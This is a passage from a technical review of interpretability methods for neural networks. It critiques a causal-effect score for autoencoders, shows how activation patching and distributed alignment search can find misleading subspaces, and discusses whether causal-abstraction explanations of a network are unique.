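Across all 75 networks, CES and reconstruction error had a correlation of −0.886, so CES may mostly measure how well a network reconstructs its input. Roy and colleagues reply that poor reconstruction is the mechanism by which a strong penalty lowers CES. In their account, the penalty limits the code, and the limited code causes poor reconstruction.

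But the two measures are also related by arithmetic. Take one output column with a variance of 1 and a linear decoder with one latent variable, fitted by least squares. If the reconstruction explains a fraction R² of the variance, the error is 1 − R², and moving the latent variable by one standard deviation moves the output by R. A calibrated sweep moves it by 1.5 standard deviations on average, so:

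CES = 1.5·√(1 − error)

An error of 0.25 gives a CES of 1.3, and an error of 1 gives a CES of 0. The relationship is looser in real decoders, which are nonlinear and have more latent variables. But a decoder whose output barely varies must still have both a low CES and a high error, so the two can occur together without either causing the other.

The useful question is therefore whether CES reveals anything that reconstruction error doesn't. Roy and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence:

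- **Credit Default.** Three architectures have similar errors of 0.246, 0.247 and 0.259, but CES values of 0.160, 0.157 and 0.183. The network with the highest CES even has the highest error of the three, which reconstruction quality cannot explain. This is good evidence, though from a single dataset.
- **dSprites.** They write that CES differences on dSprites, where all errors are similar, produce 9 of the 11 significant comparisons between architectures. But those tests pooled all five datasets. With three seeds, the test they used cannot give a p-value below 0.25, so dSprites alone could not have produced any significant result.
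- **Adjusted values.** The order of the architectures stays the same after they remove the part of CES that error predicts, although the differences shrink. This addresses the question most directly, but they don't report how much remains.

The dSprites errors are also strange. All five architectures have errors of about 0.25, as a uniform grey image would. Each dSprites image is a small white shape on a black background, so an entirely black output would have a much lower error, equal to the fraction of white pixels. Perhaps the program rescaled the pixels before training, although Roy and colleagues describe using the binary values unchanged. If it didn't, the networks hardly reconstruct the images. Until this is clear, dSprites is a poor example of good reconstruction.

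The same relationship affects the finding that CES is the best score for telling architectures apart. CES separated nine of the ten pairs of architectures, while modularity separated none. Reconstruction error, which requires no intervention, was not among the scores tested but might have separated nearly as many pairs.

### Are circuits in tabular networks less modular?

In the tabular study, average modularity is 26% lower on tabular data (0.092) than on images (0.125), not about 50% lower as stated in the abstract. Only two of the five architectures have a gap close to 50%. The standard VAE scored 0.087 on tables and 0.167 on dSprites, and FactorVAE scored 0.066 and 0.126. The β-VAE scored higher on tables (0.132) than on dSprites (0.087).

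Roy and colleagues attribute the reversal to the few remaining active variables taking on narrow roles. It could also come from variables that barely respond, because they count as much as active ones in the modularity score. The overall gap of 0.033 also calls for caution, since random groups of features score 0.080 on average and dSprites is the only image dataset.

Comparisons of CES between tables and images have a different problem, because CES depends on the scale of the data. Multiplying every column by 2 and training an otherwise equivalent network would double CES. The higher average CES on dSprites (0.150, against 0.113 on tables) may therefore reflect how the data were scaled. Roy and colleagues conclude that comparisons between tables and images are "unconditionally valid" because they prove that CES does not depend on how a researcher groups the features. The proof is correct,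 but it does not rule out differences caused by scale.

### Does specificity predict useful codes?

To test whether the scores predict practical usefulness, Roy and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each network's latent code. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Specificity, which is high when a latent variable affects only a small part of the output, had the strongest correlation with AUC (0.460) and was negatively correlated with robustness (−0.542). CES was weakly negatively correlated with AUC (−0.231).

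The correlation doesn't support the recommendation to choose architectures by specificity, because it pools all five datasets, and some prediction tasks are easier than others. A dataset with high specificity and an easy task would create a positive correlation even if specificity made no difference within any dataset. For a similar reason, the pooled CES–DCI correlation in the image study had the opposite sign to two of the correlations within datasets.

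The spread of the scores suggests this is a serious concern. On dSprites, specificity varied between seeds by at most 0.002. Across the four tabular datasets, the standard deviation for a single architecture was between 0.021 and 0.026, while the highest and lowest architecture averages differed by only 0.015. Most of the variation therefore seems to come from the datasets. To choose an architecture for a particular dataset, a researcher would need to know the correlation within that dataset.

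It is also unclear what the score measures in the tabular study. The image study's formula gives at least 0.12 for an image of 4,096 pixels and at least about 0.2 for a table of 100 columns, but the tabular study reports averages of about 0.05 without stating a new formula.

### What did removing a level test?

The image study includes an ablation test meant to show that every level is necessary. The researchers removed one level at a time and checked which of four scores they could still compute:

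| Level removed | Scores lost |
|---|---|
| 1. Input change | Modularity |
| 2. Latent intervention | CES and specificity |
| 3. Activation patching | None |
| 4. Mediation analysis | Mediation strength |

The researchers conclude that each level provides unique information, and that latent sweeps alone keep only 50% of the framework's diagnostic capability. But each score is defined by a particular experiment, so removing the experiment removes the score, whichever trained network is tested. The 50% means that two of the four scores remain, and adding another score based on latent sweeps would raise it to 60%.

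Whether a level is necessary could be tested by checking if it helps predict something that the other levels cannot, such as performance on a later task. The published values suggest that mediation strength would add little. The standard VAE and FactorVAE differed in mediation strength by less than 2% on every dataset, while their CES differed by 7% to 16% on four of the five. Activation patching has no summary score to compare.

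Nearly all the main comparative findings come from level 2: the CES–DCI relationship, the collapse on Adult Income and the differences between architectures. Level 1 added the response matrix, but the modularity calculated from it did not distinguish the architectures in the tabular study or predict classifier performance. At levels 3 and 4, patching whole layers of a sequential encoder cannot show which layer matters.

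The modularity results also changed between versions of the image study. In the first version, the β-VAE had the most modular code of three architectures (0.438), but FactorVAE was better disentangled. That version called this the "modularity paradox" and proposed that disentanglement depends on modularity multiplied by CES. The product correlated at 0.94 with disentanglement, but with only three architectures, a correlation that strong occurs by chance about one time in five. In the expanded version, the β-VAE's modularity on dSprites was 0.001, the lowest of all six architectures, so the paradox no longer appeared.

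Using several levels helps most clearly in the tabular β-VAE, where CES tests the decoder and patching tests the encoder. Researchers could extend this to individual latent variables by multiplying the level 1 and level 2 results for each input. Neither study reports these products, although both collected most of the measurements needed.

### Beyond autoencoders

Both studies propose extending the framework to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The closest attempt so far is *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models* (Roy, 2025), which used a 262-million-parameter network and two sets of 2,000 face images, one synthetic and one from CelebA. It removes groups of layers and measures attention patterns, but leaves interventions at several levels to future work.

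Removing the middle layers increased the error by 154%, while removing the early encoder layers increased it by 24%. Roy suggests that the middle layers are a bottleneck through which all information must pass. But the network has skip connections from its encoder to its decoder, so information can bypass the middle layers. Removing a layer's output by setting it to zero also removes contributions that don't depend on the image.

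Patching and mediation analysis would be more informative here than in the VAEs, because the skip connections provide alternative routes to the output. A researcher could change one facial attribute in the input, restore the middle layers to their baseline activations, and measure how much of the effect still reaches the output through the skip connections.

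## Can an intervention succeed through an unused pathway?

In the example network, setting z3 to 0.8 raises y from 0 to 4 without changing a. Setting a = 1 produces the same output, but here the network reaches it by a route that natural inputs never use. Someone who saw only the output might conclude that z3 carries the effect of a.

Activation patching uses only values from real runs, but it can combine them in ways that no single input does.

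### Combining two real runs

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that this happens even in a very simple case. Suppose the natural activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r around the point (0, 0). A researcher takes the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r). Both points are in the disc, but the patched point is (r, r), and its distance from the centre is:

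√(r² + r²) = √2·r

That is 41% beyond the edge, the worst case. If the natural points are spread evenly over the disc, about 9% of random swaps land outside it. If they all lie on the edge, as when a network stores an angle as a point on a circle, half the swaps land outside and almost all the others land inside.

Grant and colleagues also prove that swaps are always safe only if the natural activations include every combination of the values that the individual coordinates take. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes meets this condition. Patching a whole layer of a sequential network avoids the problem because everything after the patch matches the other run.

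Grant and colleagues then tested three methods on language models. The first adds the average difference in activations between two conditions to an activation, the second replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and the third swaps a learned subspace between activations. They compared natural and altered activations by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that points must move to turn one set into the other. For all three methods, the distance between natural and altered activations was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. They stress that this alone doesn't invalidate the methods.

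### Harmless and harmful departures

The size of a departure from the network's natural state doesn't determine whether it affects the output. Setting z4 to 100 would put the example network in an extremely unnatural state without changing the output, while setting z3 to 0.8 is a much smaller departure that changes the output completely.

In a layer with weight matrix W, a departure v is harmless to the layer's output if Wv = 0, because then W(h + v) = Wh. A departure can be harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but influences the output under the intervention. A hidden pathway undermines the claim that the network normally uses a subspace, but not the claim that the subspace can control the output.

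Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that sums three ReLU units and assigns an input to class A if the sum is positive. Each class has two natural states. Adding the difference between the class averages to each class B state makes the network classify both as class A. In one case, the only unit active after the intervention is inactive in all four natural states, while in the other, the active unit is also active for natural class A inputs. The intervention succeeds both times, so its success rate can't distinguish the two routes.

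They also move each altered state to the nearest point on the line segment between the two natural class A states. The network then no longer assigns the altered states to class A. They see this as confirmation that the departure from natural states caused the original effect. But the network doesn't necessarily treat an average of natural states as it treats natural ones. Here, both altered states move to the midpoint of the class A states, which has a score of 0, so this check would also reject the success that used a natural unit.

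A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extension of the same network, the altered state produces class A as expected while a separate context variable is below 0.75, so tests in that range would miss the problem. Above 0.75, the altered state switches to a third class, whereas natural states switch only at 1.25.

### Learning which subspace to swap

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so patching single neurons may miss it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such variables. DAS rotates the activations into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates with values from another run, and rotates the result back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, until the swaps produce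 the outputs that a hypothesis predicts.

One of their examples is a network that answers "true" only if its inputs p and q are both 1. It has two hidden neurons:

h1 = 0.94·p − 0.34·q, h2 = 0.34·p + 0.94·q

The answer is "true" if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8. Suppose a researcher thinks that h1 represents p, and copies the value of h1 from the run with p = q = 1 into the run with p = 0 and q = 1. The sum becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false", although changing p to 1 should make it "true". Rotating the two neurons by 20 degrees recovers p and q as separate coordinates, and copying the first coordinate between the same runs then gives "true".

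The usual score for DAS is interchange accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer. In a network that decides whether two pairs of objects are both matched or both mismatched, Geiger and colleagues found subspaces with an accuracy of 100%. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to also learn the size of the subspace. Maps more flexible than a rotation raise a further problem, because they can fit almost any hypothesis.

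DAS selects a subspace by the answers that patching it produces, so its objective does not favour the pathway the network normally uses. Grant and colleagues add a loss that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations that have the variable values the swap should produce. When this loss had a small weight, patched activations in a 7-billion-parameter model moved closer to natural ones and accuracy did not fall.

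Grant and colleagues also tried a variant of the loss that applies only to the learned causal directions, using artificial activations from ten classes. The earth mover's distance along those directions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned rotations worked better on classes left out of training. But the loss reduces both harmless and harmful departures, and a smaller departure can still activate a hidden pathway. The loss also requires natural examples with the right combination of values, which were so rare in the language-model dataset that they had to generate more. Its target is an average, which may itself be unnatural, like the midpoint in their small network.

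### How a misleading subspace works

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how DAS can find a subspace that seems to carry a variable but does not. The construction combines a disconnected direction, which responds to the input but has no effect on the output, with a dormant direction, which could affect the output but doesn't respond to the input. In the example network, z4 is disconnected and z3 is dormant.

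To patch along a direction v of length 1, a researcher measures how far each of the two activations extends along v, and adds the difference times v to the activation in the receiving run. Let v point equally along z3 and z4, so that both its coordinates are 0.71. Between a = 0 and a = 1, the activation's extent along v grows by 0.71. The patch therefore adds 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5 to both variables:

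| Patched direction | z3 after the patch | z4 after the patch | Output | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal mixture of z3 and z4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| z1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

The mixture has a higher recovery than z1, even though z1 carries part of the effect. The change in z4 determines the size of the patch, and the mixture turns part of that change into a change in z3.

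Feedforward layers in language models have plenty of room for such mixtures. In GPT-2 small, each has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activity have no effect downstream. Makelov and colleagues tested layer 8 on the name-identification task. They used DAS to find a single direction for the order of the two names, then measured the percentage of the score difference between the names that each patch removed. A value above 100% means the patch reverses the model's preference on average.

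| What they patched | Feedforward layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later computation reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole component | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "later computation" means the name mover heads. The direction there works almost as well without the part that these heads ignore. In the feedforward layer, removing the ignored part eliminates most of the effect, and patching the whole layer has a small opposite effect.

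Makelov and colleagues also ran DAS on a version of the layer with random weights, adding the resulting change to the real layer's output. The effect was even larger than with the trained weights, so it can't depend on anything the layer had learned. They expect such directions in any feedforward layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

The same mechanism helps explain why fact editing can succeed at layers where tracing finds little effect. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found single directions that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, although patching the whole layer had little effect. In layers 20 to 35, ROME's weight edits were nearly equivalent to changing the activations along one direction. Removing the part of that direction that has no downstream effect made these activation changes stop working.

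### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as facts about the geometry of representations and doubt that the experiments show a problem in practice.

The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Patching the direction in the feedforward layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and Wu and colleagues got about 4% in their own run. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find any structure, since DAS often reaches much higher accuracy, including about 70% in the residual stream of the same model. They add that the score difference can mislead. For example, if a patch lowers one name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25%, half the difference between the two names disappears, but the model's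 answer stays the same.

That example is less relevant to these prompts, where the correct name is typically about 33 times as likely as the other. Removing 46.7% of the score difference lowers that ratio to about 6. This is a large effect for one of several components that carry the same signal, even if it rarely changes the answer.

Their criticism of the factual experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may only produce one particular answer. The name-identification experiment doesn't have this flaw, because the test sentences used new names and a new template.

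Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for misleading directions rejects genuine ones. Their example is a network with hidden values h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and output y = 2·h2 + h3. The genuine direction is h3. Removing the part that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and by their calculation, patching along this vector keeps only 20% of the effect. But the patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and this one has a length of 0.45. Patching along the rescaled vector keeps the full effect.

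The rescaled test doesn't help Makelov and colleagues in this network either. The output is a single number that depends on a single direction. Removing the part of a direction that doesn't affect the output therefore turns every usable direction into that one, so even a misleading direction passes. This network is too small to test the method, whereas the GPT-2 layer outputs 768 numbers.

The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as a variable. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the layer could contain two real signals that normally cancel, and that a patch along one direction would separate them. They consider exact cancellation unlikely, and the random-weights result supports that view. But neither group could independently check which successful patches in a trained model used the normal mechanism.

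### Planting pathways to get a known answer

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each added unit responds to one direction in the input of a feedforward layer and becomes active only above a threshold, which is set slightly higher than the largest value on any benchmark prompt. The pathways are therefore inactive on all these prompts and don't change the models' answers, but an intervention can activate them.

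The experiments covered 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations. The two main tasks were choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that" and choosing a singular or plural verb. If switching off the unused pathways flips the answer back, the original success depended on them and came through the wrong mechanism.

The table shows how well two methods identify these cases among successful interventions. Each score is an AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. The distance is from the altered activation to the nearest natural one. The ranges cover both tasks and all four models.

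| Planted pathway | How it acts | Distance | Clamping test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Through new units | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 |
| Hijack | Through one existing neuron | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 |
| Distributed | Through 64 existing neurons | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 |
| In-range | Through 128 neurons, each kept within its natural range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 |

On the pronoun task, nearest-neighbour distance and a related measure based on local directions of variation both scored 0.21–0.46, so wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can be enough to change the decision through a planted pathway, while the normal mechanism often requires a larger one. Reversing the measure would not give a reliable detector, because distance scored up to 0.62 on the verb task in Pythia-6.9B.

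### The clamping test

Liu and Chen's own test looks for unusual activity downstream of the intervention and checks whether the answer depends on it:

1. Run natural prompts and group them by answer. For each neuron in the later feedforward layers, record the range that contains 99.8% of its values in each group.
2. Run the intervention and record the answer and its margin, the score of the chosen answer minus that of the alternative.
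3. Repeat the intervention, but force each later neuron to stay within its range for natural runs with the same answer. Work layer by layer, so that later layers receive the corrected values.
4. Divide the loss in margin by the typical margin on natural prompts, counting any gain as zero.

Suppose the typical margin is 4, the intervention gives a margin of 5, and clamping reduces it to 0.5. The score is the drop of 4.5 divided by 4, or about 1.1, so the unusual activity supplied more than a typical margin. If nothing downstream uses the unusual activity, the score is 0.

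The silent pathways are an easy case because clamping new units to their natural value of zero nearly switches the pathway off. The in-range pathways are much harder because every neuron has an ordinary value and only the combination is unusual. Liu and Chen also tried moving each layer's activity towards similar natural activity before clamping. This raised the in-range scores to 0.73–0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task, but on the pronoun task they were only 0.57 for GPT-2 and 0.48 for Qwen, close to chance.

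### What DAS does when a shortcut exists

When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with silent, hijack or distributed pathways, those pathways supplied more than half the margin in 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task. On the verb task, the share ranged from under 1% to 7% in GPT-2 but from 47% to 76% in Qwen. High interchange accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the normal mechanism if an easier route exists.

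These percentages show that DAS will use a planted pathway, but they don't measure how often trained models contain similar ones, because Liu and Chen deliberately made the planted pathways powerful. A version of DAS that had to avoid the genuine direction and the 32 directions of greatest variation still succeeded on 8–26% of pronoun examples, mostly through planted pathways.

On the pronoun task in GPT-2, nearly 100% of ordinary DAS successes came through the planted pathways. A penalty on unnatural downstream activity cut that share to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. With the penalty, the restricted version's remaining successes still came almost entirely through planted pathways. Liu and Chen have not tested the penalty on larger models.

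### What happens in unmodified models?

In models without planted pathways, Liu and Chen counted how many successful interventions had a clamping score above 1. With standard patching and DAS, at most 0.8% did in GPT-2 and Pythia, and none did in Qwen. In Pythia-6.9B, they also tested a restricted DAS that had to avoid the genuine direction and one main direction of variation. It succeeded on 24–33% of examples, depending on the task, but none of its 2,232 successes scored above 1. The genuine signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions.

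Qwen was the exception. When restricted DAS had to avoid the genuine direction and either one or four main directions, about 30% of its successes on the verb task scored above 1 (49 of 154 and 47 of 155). All of these came from patches at the final token in layer 20, where patching the whole activation produced none. The neurons involved are active on natural prompts, but the intervention pushed them outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because there is no planted pathway to switch off and later layers may respond to the clamping itself.

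To find out what this count can miss, they applied it to the models with planted pathways. In this positive control, the count detected 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes through silent, hijack and distributed pathways, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways. In Pythia-6.9B, the in-range detection rate was no higher than 0.3%, so even if half of that model's 2,232 successes had used in-range pathways, the count would have found only about three of them.

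The threshold also excludes some decisions with small margins. If the typical margin is 4 and clamping reduces a margin of 3 to 0, the score is only 0.75, even though the whole decision depended on unusual activity. The test covers only feedforward neurons at the final word position, and only every second feedforward layer in the two largest models. It could therefore miss a hidden route through attention heads or earlier words.

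## Is the localisation unique?

Even when an intervention works through a network's normal mechanism, more than one set of variables may describe that mechanism. At every level, the researcher first decides what counts as a variable, such as a neuron, a whole layer or a direction found with DAS, and several choices can fit the same experiments.

### The choice of coordinates

Suppose a network has two latent variables, z1 and z2, and its output is y = z1. Raising z1 by 1 raises y by 1, and z2 has no effect. We can describe the same code with axes rotated by 45 degrees:

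u1 = (z1 − z2)/√2, u2 = (z1 + z2)/√2

In these coordinates, the output is:

y = (u1 + u2)/√2 ≈ 0.71·u1 + 0.71·u2

One effect of 1 has become two effects of 0.71, although the network is the same. A researcher using the first set of axes would report that a single variable controls the output, while a researcher using the second would report that two variables control it equally.

Training data may not determine which axes are right. The standard normal distribution in a VAE's penalty is the same in every direction, so a rotated code fits it equally well, and a decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same images. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2018) proves more generally that, for any two or more independent latent variables, infinitely many models produce exactly the same data from latent variables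 that mix the original ones. A method that uses only the data can't distinguish these models, so a code that separates the factors of one model must mix those of another.

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the theorem applies to arbitrary datasets, while real data may have structure that leads some models to the right axes. Without labels or other supervision, researchers must rely on assumptions about the model and the data.

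A VAE has one such assumption built in, a diagonal posterior, which means that its encoder gives each latent variable independent noise. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) shows that this noise pushes the decoder towards axes along which small changes move the output in directions at right angles to one another. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, chooses its axes in much the same way.

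In the two-variable example, suppose z1 has a posterior variance of 0.01 and its means have a variance of 0.99, while z2 carries no information and has a posterior variance of 1. The average penalty is 2.3 for z1 and 0 for z2. With the rotated axes, noise in either u1 or u2 reaches the output. Giving both a posterior variance of 0.01 keeps y equally precise with the smallest total penalty, about 4.1. Training therefore favours the original axes, where the total is only 2.3.

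This preference disappears if both variables need equal precision, because noise of equal size in every direction stays the same after a rotation. For example, the horizontal and vertical positions of a shape might need equal precision. The favoured axes are also those that keep reconstruction error low, and these may differ from the factors a researcher has in mind.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

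Researchers who study language models often start with a hypothesis about the algorithm and then look for its variables in the network. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a hypothesis fits. It compares the network with a high-level model, a simple algorithm with a few named variables, and maps each variable to a part of the network. The high-level model is an abstraction of the network if swapping a variable's value always has the same result as the matching swap in the network.

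In an example from the Stanford AI Lab, a network adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two, stores their sum as S, and then adds the third. For the input (1, 3, 5), S is 4 and the output is 9. For (4, 5, 6), S is 9. Replacing the 4 with this 9 in the first run makes the hypothesised algorithm output 9 + 5 = 14. The researcher then makes the same swap in the network neuron that supposedly holds S. If the network also outputs 14, the hypothesis has passed one test.

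All three algorithms always give the same answer without an intervention, but they give different answers after the swap. If the neuron held the sum of the last two numbers, the output would be 1 + 11 = 12. If it held the sum of the first and third, the output would be 3 + 10 = 13.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, express the requirement as an equation. With τ for the mapping from network states to algorithm states, i for an intervention on the network, and ω(i) for the matching intervention on the algorithm:

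τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

In the usual version, each variable of the algorithm has its own non-overlapping part of the network. Mediation analysis fits the same framework, with a high-level model of only three variables: the input, the mediator and the output.

Perfect agreement means that the algorithm correctly predicts the result of every swap in the tested set, so a researcher can use it to control the network. But a different algorithm might also pass the test, and the same algorithm might pass when matched to a different part of the network. In practice, researchers test only a sample of swaps, so the interchange accuracy they report also depends on the inputs in the sample.

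### Flexible mappings fit any algorithm

DAS uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear mapping. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any restriction on the mapping, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The proof makes several further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
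- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

Because each input produces distinct activations, a sufficiently complicated mapping can work like a lookup table, encoding which inputs went into a swap and supplying activations that lead to the algorithm's answer. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the mapping performs.

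Sutter and colleagues also tested mappings that a program can learn from examples. In one task, a small three-layer network compared two pairs of objects, as in the original DAS experiments. When the mapping was a rotation, the interchange accuracy of two algorithms dropped substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that their variables are in earlier layers. When the mapping was a ten-layer reversible neural network, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers and so no longer indicated a location. The most complex mappings reached over 80% even when the network under study had random weights. A third algorithm, which copies the first object, stayed at about 50%, probably because the mapping was not flexible enough.

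The other task was name identification in Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one inner variable, recording whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, yet nonlinear mappings reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. In the largest model, an eight-layer mapping was nearly perfect throughout training, even though the model did not begin to learn the task until around step 3,000. Rotations came close to perfect only after full training.

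### Many explanations of one small network

Explanations can multiply even without flexible mappings. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to list the candidates exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways:

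- **Circuit first.** They ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that match the activations of each neuron. Each circuit had 536 such interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total.
- **Algorithm first.** They took two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons in which every swap agrees with the algorithm. They found 159 mappings, with at least one for each algorithm.

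A neuron can have several interpretations because a logic gate has only two values. Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of the two inputs, which is 0, 1 or 2. If we count values above 0.5 as "on", the neuron is an OR gate, and if we count only values above 1.5, it is an AND gate. Both interpretations simplify the same sum, so they hardly conflict. Mappings that place the same variable in different neurons conflict more seriously, and the totals include both kinds.

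Increasing the width of the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first search, and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks that computed several gates at once had fewer explanations, with a significant decline up to four gates. XOR has only four inputs, which rule out few explanations, so a single simple task probably exaggerates how many explanations fit a network.

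*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a reason to expect several circuits in language models too. If the output is roughly a sum of contributions from connections between components, different subsets of connections can have nearly the same sum, because even twenty connections have more than a million subsets. When the model's answer scores well above the alternatives, small differences between these sums don't change it. Assuming local linearity, the paper proves that faithful circuits with little overlap exist.

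### Which explanations should researchers keep?

One response is to restrict the mapping. Sutter and colleagues suggest linear mappings when researchers have reason to believe that the network stores the relevant variables linearly. They know of no principled way to balance a mapping's accuracy against its complexity when researchers have no such reason.

Even linear mappings can support a false hypothesis. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, tested an invented rule in which male subjects take singular verbs and female subjects take plural ones. English has no such rule, so there is no reason to expect Pythia-1B to follow it. They trained a mapping that rotates the activations and then applies a linear transformation to two of the new coordinates. Swapping one of these coordinates between sentences strongly shifted the model's preference between singular and plural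 verbs, though the effect was weaker with rotations alone. The mapping combined a direction that distinguishes gender with one that controls verb number, much like the mixture of z3 and z4 in the example network.

The same kind of mapping seemed to find the variable for "carry the one" in Llama-3.1-8B. The intended swap changes the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But removing both coordinates lowered accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model adds almost as well without them. This is strong but not conclusive evidence against the explanation, because other components may have compensated for the loss.

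Another response is to test explanations on new inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that a network implements any algorithm for which some mapping exists, because the mapping lets a researcher control the network. But they deny that all these algorithms are good explanations, because a good one should also predict behaviour in new situations. For example, if a child uses a general test of sameness to compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces.

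The nonlinear mappings for name identification fail this requirement, since their accuracy was low on names absent from training. However, the new inputs have to differ from the training data in a relevant way. The mapping from gender to verb number also worked on held-out sentences, because those sentences followed the same invented rule as the training sentences.

Researchers can also accept several explanations and report what they have in common. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, work out when this is possible for explanations that differ by a change of coordinates. They group variables into blocks and match each block to one high-level concept. Any invertible change within the blocks preserves every abstraction built on them, as does moving coordinates to new positions, if the researcher updates the mapping to match. Any other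 change breaks at least one abstraction.

Patching z1 and z2 together as a single block transfers the full effect with either set of axes. This result is coarser, because we no longer claim to know which coordinate matters.

How closely the surviving explanations must agree depends on the researcher's purpose. Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not matter if the aim is to predict or control a network, and someone who only wants to change its answer can use any circuit that works. But a claim that a specific neuron performs a computation requires all the surviving explanations to agree about that neuron. Similarly, for learned representations, *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) proposes checking whether all the best solutions share the desired properties.

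### Does another level narrow the choice?

Another level can rule out an explanation only if the remaining explanations predict different results for the new experiment. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes a case where they do. Yavuz gave the language model Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and selected 12 neurons that affected the answer when set to zero. Setting all 12 to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect.

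This result could mean that the neurons carry information about the particular question, or that they supply a constant signal the model needs for every question. Repeating the experiment on ten new questions gave a similar reduction of 24%, which fits both explanations equally well.

Activation patching can distinguish these explanations because a constant signal is the same in every run. When Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the preference changed by at most about 1%. This level 3 result counts against the first explanation, at least for these questions.

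In the network with y = z1, by contrast, no level can choose between the two sets of axes. Suppose z1 copies a factor a, z2 copies another factor b, and a changes from 0 to 1 while b stays at 0:

| Level | Measurement | z1 | z2 | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Response to a | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | Change in y when the variable rises by 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | Change in y after denoising | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
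| 4 | Share of the effect lost after noising | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The levels agree for both sets of axes. In each case, the response times the sensitivity gives the mediated effect, and the mediated effects add up to 1. Setting u1 is the same as setting a particular combination of z1 and z2, so both descriptions predict the same result for every intervention.

The original axes may still be preferred because they give a simpler description. Changing b has no effect on y, and with the original axes no effect passes through either variable. With the rotated axes, the same change has an effect of −0.5 through u1 and 0.5 through u2, which cancel. No further intervention can confirm this preference for simplicity.

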